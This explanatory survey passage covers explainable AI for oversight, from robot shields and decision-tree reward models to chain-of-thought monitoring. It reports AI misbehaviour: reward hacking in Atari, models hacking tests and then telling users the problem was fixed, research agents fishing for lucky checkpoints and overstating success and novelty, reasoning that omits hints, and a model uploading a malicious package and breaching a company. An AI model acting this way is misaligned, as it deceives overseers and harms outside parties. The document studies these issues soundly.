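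A program called a shield checked every action before the robot carried it out. If the action was unsafe, the shield replaced it with a random safe one. It then substituted the action the person would prefer, provided that action was safe and the robot's estimate for it was at least as high as for the action already selected. For example, if going north and going south round an obstacle both had an estimate of 5, the shield would pick whichever the person preferred. If north had 5 and south 4, the shield would switch to a preferred south only when the selected action had an estimate of 4 or lower. Whenever the shield changed an action, the robot explained why it had taken one action over another.

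Every participant saw four versions of the robot: with preferences, with explanations, with both, and with neither. They rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, how well they understood what it would do next, and how closely it behaved as they expected. The version with both scored significantly higher than the version with neither on all three ratings, and higher than the version with explanations alone. Preferences alone scored higher than explanations alone on understanding why the robot moved as it did. Angelopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference between explanations alone and neither, though they had predicted that explanations alone would score higher.

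The ratings may reflect the robot's obedience as much as participants' understanding of it, so they are weak evidence that explanations work only when the robot also does what people want. Participants stated a preference every time, even when the robot was going to ignore it, and a robot that goes north after someone has asked for north will naturally seem to behave as expected. One of the questions was about what the robot would do next, but nobody had to make a prediction, so a person could give a high rating and still be wrong about what it would do.

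### Feeling sure and being right

In the game studies, people's confidence did not always match their accuracy. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people chose more accurately between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games when they saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS instead of random clips, but they were no more confident. For the other two pairs of agents, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of clips, but confidence was higher with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair and with random clips for the other. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short video don't know what it has left out.

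Satisfaction ratings are also a poor guide to which explanations help people most. In the motorway study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars made people more accurate but not more confident or more satisfied. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated reward bars and key-moment films almost the same, between 5.34 and 5.39, although the bars led to much better answers. Solomon's participants were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of comparison. They thought the feedback board best showed the effect of their teaching, but the contrasting board was the one that helped them catch harmful updates.

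The more serious worry is that an explanation makes people trust an agent that doesn't deserve it. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that people also felt safer and more comfortable with the more transparent robot, and thought it more reliable. These were questionnaire answers, which could have risen just as much if the robot had been dangerous. Solomon and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang's group that people often keep trusting an AI system after an update makes it worse. They take that work and a study by Bansal's group as evidence that explanations can change how much people trust a system more than how well they judge when to trust it. Shi's study also supports this concern, since people did worse with suggestions from AI assistants on the questions that the AI got wrong.

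Explanations can be designed to expose an agent's failures, which should lower trust when it is too high. Solomon's study offers some support for this. After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. Among people who had seen contrasting boards, those who let the agent play had trained significantly better agents than those who didn't. No other group showed this difference, so their decisions to delegate had little to do with how good their agents were. Agents trained by people who saw contrasting boards also scored higher on average, with 9.77 points compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for the message alone.

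People who saw contrasting boards also delegated to the agent more often, although the difference was significant only in comparison with those who saw random boards. More delegation may not be a good sign, because on average participants in every group rated the agent as a worse player than themselves. If they were right, many who delegated would have earned more by playing themselves. A full test of whether their trust was justified would compare each agent's score with that of the person who trained it.

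## Reward models that people can read: decision trees fitted to preferences

An overseer who can inspect a reward model may find a fault in it before the agent acts on that fault. Watching the agent may not reveal the fault, because a reward model can give sensible scores to everything the agent has done so far and absurd scores to actions the agent hasn't tried yet.

### Good reward models that later failed

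*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2017 method. The agents first imitated an expert's play in nine Atari games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them made by a program. As in 2017, the researchers used the game scores to check the learned reward but hid them from the agents.

In one test, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models that had already produced successful agents and used them to train new agents from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement, even though the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. They discovered behaviour that the model overrated, and the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. Agents kept exploiting the reward model's errors only when it was frozen,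 much as the endless Pong rallies appeared when all the comparisons came at the start of training.

People's comparisons caused other problems. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward was sometimes higher if the agent let the ball go past and got an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. The researchers could find these mismatches by plotting the learned reward against the game's own score, but an overseer whose task has no score needs another way to check.

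### Probing a neural reward model

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that a goal may be easier to understand than the behaviour that achieves it. Someone being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict the driver's turns but knows the destination. Inspecting the reward also shows whether an agent behaves badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed to maximise a good one.

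Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce known rewards, which should be easier than learning from people's comparisons. In their simplest task, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal square and gets a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward model's input is a picture of the grid before each move and another after it. A saliency map showed that the model was not using the first picture, although applying the true rule requires that picture to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

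They tested this with pictures that the task would never produce. When they deleted the goal, the model output nearly 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it output nearly 0. The model had learned to reward the disappearance of the goal. In the original grid, the goal disappears only when the agent covers it, so this rule produces the same rewards there as one that rewards reaching the goal.

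Even in a new grid with two goals, an agent trained on the faulty reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, because standing on a goal still scored slightly higher than standing elsewhere. The reward model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

The reward model for Seaquest, a submarine game, relied mainly on the score display. The model for Breakout relied on the ball instead, because Breakout updates its display one step too late to be useful. Removing the display from Seaquest made the model's output much noisier, but an agent could still learn from it. That agent scored 540 points, compared with 712 for one trained with the display. Removing the display lowered the score of an agent trained on the true reward by more, from 1,746 to 934.

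Michaud and colleagues conclude that these methods can show when a reward model's output will change, but not whether the change matters. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes can ruin it. They also warn that overseers could gain a false sense of security when probing finds no faults, since it finds only those that someone thinks to test for.

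### Fitting a tree to comparisons

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) made the reward model readable from the start by using a decision tree. The tree is a series of questions about named quantities, such as "is the distance to the goal at least 5.84?", that lead to endpoints called leaves. Each leaf has one reward, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. The weights in Akrour's 2011 robot system were also readable, but each one referred to a cluster of sensor readings rather than a named quantity.

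The coffee robot can show how the algorithm builds a tree. Suppose a person has watched three runs of ten steps each and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The algorithm first gives each run a score. It treats a firm preference as a 90 per cent chance that the chosen run is better, which means a gap of 1.28 between the two scores on the bell curve it uses. The three gaps can't all be 1.28, because the gap between A and C must equal the other two combined. The least-squares compromise is 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C. Only the relative sizes matter, so the example uses 10, 0 and −10.

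| Run | Steps near people | Steps away from people | Score | Score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, round by the corridor | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B, across the office | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, stuck in the meeting | 10 | 0 | −10 | −1 |

The algorithm doesn't know which steps earned a run its score, so it spreads the score evenly over all of them. A leaf's reward is then the average over the steps that fall in it:

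r = Σ nᵢ(μᵢ/T) / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of steps that run i spends in the leaf, μᵢ is the run's score, and T is its length. The tree starts as a single leaf with a reward of 0. If it splits on whether the robot is near people, the leaf for "near" gets (5 × 0 + 10 × −1) / 15 = −0.67, and the other leaf gets 0.67.

To choose a split, the algorithm tries every quantity and every threshold that occurs in the data. It picks the one that most reduces the total error, where the error of a leaf is

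Σ nᵢ(μᵢ/T − r)²

The single leaf has an error of 20, and splitting on people cuts it to 6.7. Now suppose the corridor has windows along its whole length and the office has none. Splitting on windows puts all of run A in one leaf and cuts the error to 5, so the algorithm chooses windows. With this split, the reward model correctly ranks run A first but doesn't distinguish B from C, and a robot trained on it would learn to seek out windows. Anyone reading the tree would see this mistake.

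The algorithm keeps splitting until the tree has 100 leaves, then undoes the splits one at a time, starting with the latest. It selects the version that minimizes the error in predicting the person's comparisons plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. The penalty keeps the tree small enough to read and discourages splits that fit only chance patterns.

The spread of scores within each leaf also shows how uncertain its reward is, and the algorithm uses this uncertainty to choose which pairs of runs to ask about. It adds two standard deviations to each run's estimated score and favours pairs with high totals. A run with an estimate of 4 and a standard deviation of 5 counts as 14, so it is more likely to be chosen than a run with an estimate of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, which counts as 10. The questions therefore focus on runs that might be very good, and the answers expose runs that the tree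 overrates.

### Four tasks and a misdirected car

Bewley and Lecue used about 600 comparisons per task, or roughly an hour of a person's time. They first had a program compare pairs of recorded runs using the true reward. They then ran an online survey in which 62 people each judged ten pairs per task.

| Task | Program's comparisons | Survey comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright and hold it | Matched an agent trained on the true reward | Slightly below the program's result |
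| Land a spacecraft gently | Slightly below that agent | Slightly below the program's result |
| Leave a lava zone and reach food in a maze | Slightly below that agent | Crossed most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food |
| Drive a car past obstacles to a goal | Matched that agent | Sometimes reached the goal, sometimes ignored it |

The method worked on the tasks that survey participants had ranked as easier to judge. The algorithm couldn't choose its questions during the survey, so people judged mostly random pairs, which probably hurt the results.

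The car's tree explains the failure. It sensibly gives the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. But it also penalises leaving a narrow strip straight ahead of the starting position. Inside that strip, when the goal is far away, it rewards the car for facing more than about 120 degrees away from the goal.

The recorded runs explain both rules. The car always started facing right, and most runs that reached the goal drove straight ahead. Successful runs often turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many failed runs drove directly towards the goal and got stuck. As with the windows in the corridor, the algorithm rewarded something that merely accompanied success.

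The agent's reward curve would not have shown this. Bewley and Lecue describe two late runs that were both in the top 10 per cent by learned reward. The car reached the goal in one run, but in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

The researchers also trained agents while one of them compared new runs as they came in. At first they stopped the comparisons after 100 runs. The spacecraft's tree then rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the craft crashed. Spreading the same number of comparisons over 190 runs produced a tree that rewarded a slow descent and penalised a fast one, and the craft landed softly. This supports the 2017 finding that people need to keep giving feedback. It also shows the benefit of a readable model, because people can see that the first tree lacks a speed limit.

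### Trees against neural networks

The baseline in those experiments was an agent that had learned from the true reward, so the results don't show whether a neural reward model would have done better. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared tree and neural reward models on three flight tasks: falling into formation with another jet, chasing a jet that turns at random, and approaching a runway. A program made 1,000 preference comparisons per task. The researchers measured how much performance was lost with each reward model, on a scale where 0 per cent matches an agent with the true reward and 100 per cent matches random actions.

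| Median loss over ten repeats | Formation | Chase | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | −3.0% | 1.4% |
| Tree with a new splitting rule | 12.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Tree with the original rule | 28.4% | 12.6% | 6.2% |

A negative loss means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one. The new rule chooses the split that corrects the most wrongly predicted comparisons, instead of the one that best fits the runs' estimated scores. Trees did worst on formation flying, where the true reward falls smoothly with distance. A tree gives the same reward everywhere in a leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth change with a series of steps. The researchers suspect that trees lose less when the true reward has more terms and sudden jumps, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

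The true reward for the chase was

R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × sight error + 5 × |roll| + 100 × [altitude below 50])

where the sight error measures how far the other jet is from the pilot's line of sight, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The best chase tree had 17 leaves. It contained the altitude limit of 50 exactly, but its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so a reader could see that it had not learned the ideal distance of 20. One leaf gave a surprisingly high reward for being very far from the other jet. Bewley and colleagues traced it to a single step of one otherwise excellent run.

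They could also trace a rule back to the comparisons behind it. Forty-nine comparisons paired a run that broke the altitude limit with one that visited the neighbouring leaf, just above the limit, and the program preferred the second every time. An overseer who disagreed with a rule could find the judgements that produced it in the same way.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) explains why such trees might be useful in aviation. Expert pilots recognise good handling but can't always say what makes it good. A tree fitted to their comparisons could score trainees' flights and give reasons for the scores. But the experiments again used a program's preferences rather than pilots', and engineers had to help choose the 30 measurements that the trees could refer to. If they had left out altitude, no tree could have contained the altitude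 limit.

### Trees that work from pictures

A question such as "is pixel 3,041 brighter than 0.6?" would be no help to an overseer, so ordinary trees are a poor fit for tasks where the agent sees only images. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each question with a small learned function of the whole input, which gives a probability of going left:

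p(left) = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here x is the input, w and b are learned, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The output now changes smoothly with w, so the whole tree can learn from comparisons as the 2017 network did, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The trained tree can produce a reward by averaging its leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or by using only the most likely leaf. If an image has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the average is 0.6, while the most likely leaf gives 1. Using the most likely leaf is easier to explain, because one path through the tree accounts for the whole reward. But if the agent's next move raises the chance of reaching the leaf worth 1 to 90 per cent, the average rises to 0.9 while the most likely leaf still gives 1, so that reward doesn't reflect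 the agent's progress.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, likeliest leaf | Tree, average of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart, out of 200 | 179.5 | 200 | 200 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–3, % of best return | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–9, % of best return | 97.7 | 92.9 | 97.3 |
| Breakout, score | 48.9 | 16.6 | 29.3 |
| Beam Rider, score | 254.9 | 64.1 | 94.9 |

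The figures for the pole and the two Atari games are averages over the middle half of the results, and for the games the table gives the better of two versions of each tree. The trees did no worse than the neural network on the simplest task and scored a few per cent lower on the grids. In the games, they scored only a quarter to a third as high. Larger trees were also harder to read. Kalra and Brown could explain the four-leaf tree for the digits 0 to 3, which separated the digits by their strokes and curves, but found it hard to say exactly how the larger tree for all ten digits worked. The flight trees had about as many leaves as the ten-digit tree but stayed readable because their questions used familiar quantities.

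The pole task gives the clearest example of a fault that may not show in an agent's behaviour. The agent should keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training runs, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart went too far, so the tree had a clear rule about the pole's angle but none about the cart's position. An agent trained on the tree still got a perfect 200 when it started from the centre. When it started at the edge of the allowed track, it scored 7.9, compared with 185.3 for an agent trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the neural reward model, which had the same fault, scored 8.8. A reader could find the fault in the tree before training any agent.

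Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, and they found something similar in Breakout, where the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the moment the ball hits a brick. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. The tree gave no reward to screens with the flash, and agents trained on the tree's rewards hid at one side and never fired.

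The evidence from the games is weaker than the evidence from the pole task. To interpret each question in the tree, the researchers looked at the screens that went most strongly left and right, then guessed how they differed. This is closer to interpreting a saliency map than to reading a threshold. Agents trained on the tree did not fire, but neither did agents trained on the neural reward model, so the fault probably lay in the data rather than the tree.

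In all of these studies, the people who read the trees were the researchers, who knew the true reward. The 62 survey participants and the author who judged new runs supplied comparisons, but nobody tested whether an overseer could find a fault in a tree. These studies show that a person can read such a model, a weaker result than the user studies of game agents aimed for.

### Approving a reward before the agent uses it

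In the workshop paper *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) give the overseer a more specific job. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. At least four rewards fit these demonstrations. The car might stop for people and ignore dogs, stop only for people with dogs, stop for people or dogs, or stop for every object, including a plastic bag. The driver wants it to stop for people or dogs, but a dog on its own is too rare to appear in the data, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't show which reward is right.

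The algorithm starts with ranked pairs of demonstrations and finds the most probable reward. The person then picks a situation and asks for an explanation of its reward. The explanation consists of the predicted reward and a number for each feature showing how much it contributed. For example, the person can reject an explanation that gives "dog" almost no weight when a dog appears with its owner. The algorithm then offers explanations from other rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the person chooses the one closest to what they meant. That choice changes the probability of each candidate reward, and the process repeats until the person approves every explanation.

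Mahmud and colleagues report that this method learned rewards in line with the demonstrator's intent in five test domains. The reward model doesn't have to be readable, as a tree is, so the method can work with a neural network. But the explanations must then be faithful to the model, and they cover only the situations that someone has asked about. A driver who never thinks of a dog on its own might still notice the problem from the low weight on "dog", but might not ask about plastic bags at all. The method also assumes that people judge the explanations accurately, which a study of real overseers would need to test.

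Software for running such a study now exists. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) describes an open-source system that trains agents from comparisons in more than 200 standard environments and collects the comparisons through a website. Before a person judges two clips, the system can generate an explanation of the agent's policy, its value estimates or its reward model. Two of the three built-in explanation methods measure how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and the third finds the training examples that most influenced that output.

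According to the abstract, human preferences produced reward models that match or outperform the true reward, but a program made the comparisons in these tests, on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. It always chose the clip with more true reward, so an explanation couldn't have changed its answers. Chouliaras and colleagues found that turning explanations on only made the experiments take longer. They also tested the website with up to 1,000 scripted users, and its median response time stayed below a tenth of a second at peak load. They split these users into two groups to imitate a controlled experiment. The same setup could be used with real people to test whether those who see explanations train better agents.

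## Language-model agents that write out their reasoning

In the earlier cases, researchers had to design the explanations, such as Sophie's gaze, a saliency map or a reward tree. Many current language models produce their own by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. Overseers can read this reasoning without special training, but they need to know whether it describes what actually led to the action.

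### From clips to text

A language model writes one token at a time, so training can treat the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to text, with people comparing passages instead of video clips. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the predicted reward when the text drifted from what the original model would have written, which limited how far the trained model could exploit errors in the reward model. Their summariser still learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article. The judges approved of the copying, and the researchers suspected that the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb.

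In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons more carefully and trained a model whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to summaries written by humans. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of instructions. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

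Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its answer. It gets a reward if, for example, its answer to a maths problem is correct or its program passes a set of tests. Training then makes the whole rewarded text more likely, including the reasoning. Normally nobody grades the reasoning itself, so whatever reasoning helps the model reach a correct answer becomes more common.

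A model's reasoning could be more honest than its answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training often rewards answers for looking helpful and harmless, while the reasoning can contain things that would be penalised in an answer. But they also see a risk in the move away from human feedback. When people wrote or judged nearly all the training data, training favoured text that people could understand. Rewards for correct answers don't favour such text, so with enough training the reasoning could drift away from readable English.

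### Why the reasoning can be informative

In a position paper, Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, encourage developers to monitor the reasoning that models write out and to avoid making it less useful for monitoring. They give two reasons why this reasoning may reveal what a model is doing.

Language-model agents need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A person can multiply 7 by 8 mentally but needs paper to multiply 4,738 by 2,916. Most language models have a similar limit, because their network performs only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. A longer chain of steps has to pass through the written text, which the network then reads back. The text is therefore part of the computation, whereas researchers produce a saliency map afterwards.

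The other reason is that models often write out thoughts from habit, even when they don't strictly need to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. A monitor, usually a second language model that reads the first one's text, can catch such remarks. But training can change this habit, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Even on a hard task, a model may need to write out only some of its reasoning. It might include the harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against a false sense of safety, which was also a concern in the user studies of game agents. Fluent text may be especially reassuring because it looks like a complete account. In Wen's study, training language models on approval made them better at arguing for wrong answers.

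### Slipping in a hint

Researchers can give a model a reason to choose a particular answer and check whether the model's text mentions that reason. This test is useful because they usually can't look inside a model and list the reasons for its answer.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The professor's opinion probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. If the model instead gives only a chemical argument for C, the reader gets a plausible explanation that omits the likely cause.

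Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard benchmarks of academic knowledge. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

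Training on correct answers improved these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints more, but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. This result is more worrying for overseers, because they would particularly want the reasoning to reveal reward hacking.

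Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and slightly different hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate varied from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

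DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies classified the reasoning differently. Young's own results show that the classification method matters a great deal. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach the answer. A second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and used three other language models to judge the remaining cases.

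| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

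The difference is clearest for the professor's opinion. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned it, but only about half presented it as a reason for the answer. An overseer who read reasoning that only mentioned the opinion would know that the model had been given it, but might think it hadn't affected the answer. A mention is still more useful than none, because the overseer could then ask the question again without the opinion.

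The test can also make a model look less faithful than it is. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Young ran each question only once without a hint. If an unsure model moves from the right answer to a random wrong one, it will land on the hinted answer a third of the time, even though the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge. Repeating each question many times with and without the hint helps separate influence from chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets, along with a method that makes such estimates less sensitive to questions where chance dominates.

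A model can copy an answer from a hint without any reasoning, so the text it writes need not contribute much to that answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a set of tests in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. A harmful plan that takes many steps may therefore be easier to spot than a copied answer. How often a model acknowledges hints also depends on the type of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

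Other researchers have tested faithfulness without hints. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. How often the answer changed varied greatly from task to task. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might say that one river is longer than another, then say the reverse when the question swaps the rivers, and give sensible reasons both times. Models trained to reason did better on this test but still produced unfaithful explanations.

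Young found an even larger difference between the reasoning and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to mention the hint again. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses most of the evidence. That includes many outside overseers, since *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

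### What a monitor can catch

Overseers mostly need to know whether a model is cheating, lying or about to cause harm, and they can know this without a complete account of why it acts. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, therefore measured how accurately a monitor could predict such properties. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, because even a clear account won't help a monitor that can't read the language it is written in.

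Their score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor is looking for cheating, its true positive rate is the share of cheating runs it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of honest runs it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 cheating runs and 10 of 100 honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another.

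The researchers built 13 evaluations. Some added a hint or another influence, as Chen's did. Others used maths problems with only a few possible solutions and checked whether the monitor could tell which one the model had used. In a third group, the model's output showed what it had done. For example, if a model passes all the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have tampered with something. In one such run, the model considered a trick and wrote that it was "arguably cheating". In another, it hacked the tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, then told the user that it had fixed the problem.

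OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning were substantially more effective in almost every setting than those that read only its actions and final answers, whose performance Guan and colleagues call "middling". Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better, even without knowing what the model eventually did, and those that saw everything did best. The reasoning was still far from a complete record, and monitors did very badly in a test of whether models change their moral judgements to please a user.

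Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to oversee, but would use more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, and helped more when the monitor read the model's reasoning about the question than when it read only the reply.

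These advantages may not last. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, but if developers train a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor, the reasoning can become less informative while the misbehaviour continues. Korbak and colleagues describe how human preferences could create a subtler version of this problem. If people see a model's reasoning while they rate its answers, they may favour answers with pleasant reasoning, and the reward model will pass that preference on to the model.

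OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring for now, since it makes hiding things from a monitor harder. A different design could remove the text altogether by letting the network reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. One recent design, which generates text by gradual refinement, seems not to have made monitoring harder; *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds a model of this kind about as easy to monitor as an ordinary one. However, the one public test that could have shown whether a monitor would catch the new model misbehaving was inconclusive, because the model never misbehaved.

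Developers have begun to consider how to protect and report monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a model with monitorability as an explicit objective. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. One condition is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks. If future models can do more without it, a monitor's good record on today's models will be a poor guide to how well it works on later ones.

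Almost all of these monitors are language models. The results show that the text contains useful evidence, but they do not show how well people would use it or whether people would be more easily persuaded by it than language models are.

### Research agents that oversold their results

In October 2026, Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI described a case in which the agents' written reasoning showed errors in what they reported. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), they asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent human-designed method the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to think of ideas, run experiments and write up the results.

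Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after allowing for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but both write-ups implied success.

The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 53 even though nothing has improved. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

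The transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did along the way, revealed much more than the write-ups. In them, both models recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). The write-ups also presented the methods as new, although the agents' reasoning showed that they had based them on existing work.

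A list of the training runs alone would have exposed the repeats. The agents' written reasoning made it much less likely that the repeats had a legitimate purpose, such as measuring how much the scores varied. Even with the reasoning, Owen and Bye consider it unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but they didn't need to know this to exclude the inflated gains.

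A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed less in what it wrote. It had probably encountered the human method in its training data, and it built its own method on a partial copy without mentioning the source. Its actions revealed this, because it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

### A real network that the model called simulated

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's investigators relied on a model's reasoning to reach a conclusion that they later withdrew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published that July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a test and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

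In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In July, Anthropic took that reasoning largely at face value and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

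In September, Anthropic revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The investigators had since tested the model's account in several ways.

The investigators first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the attack, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, only 1 per cent of actions were followed by reasoning in which the model clearly made that judgement. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the investigators asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model was working on a task whose instructions ruled out internet access. But the original model also sometimes noticed the evidence in its reasoning and dismissed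 it. At one point it wrote that a check on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

A second test resembles researchers' changes to Atari games. The investigators restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of restarts, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, as it had before the edit. If the model had attacked because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

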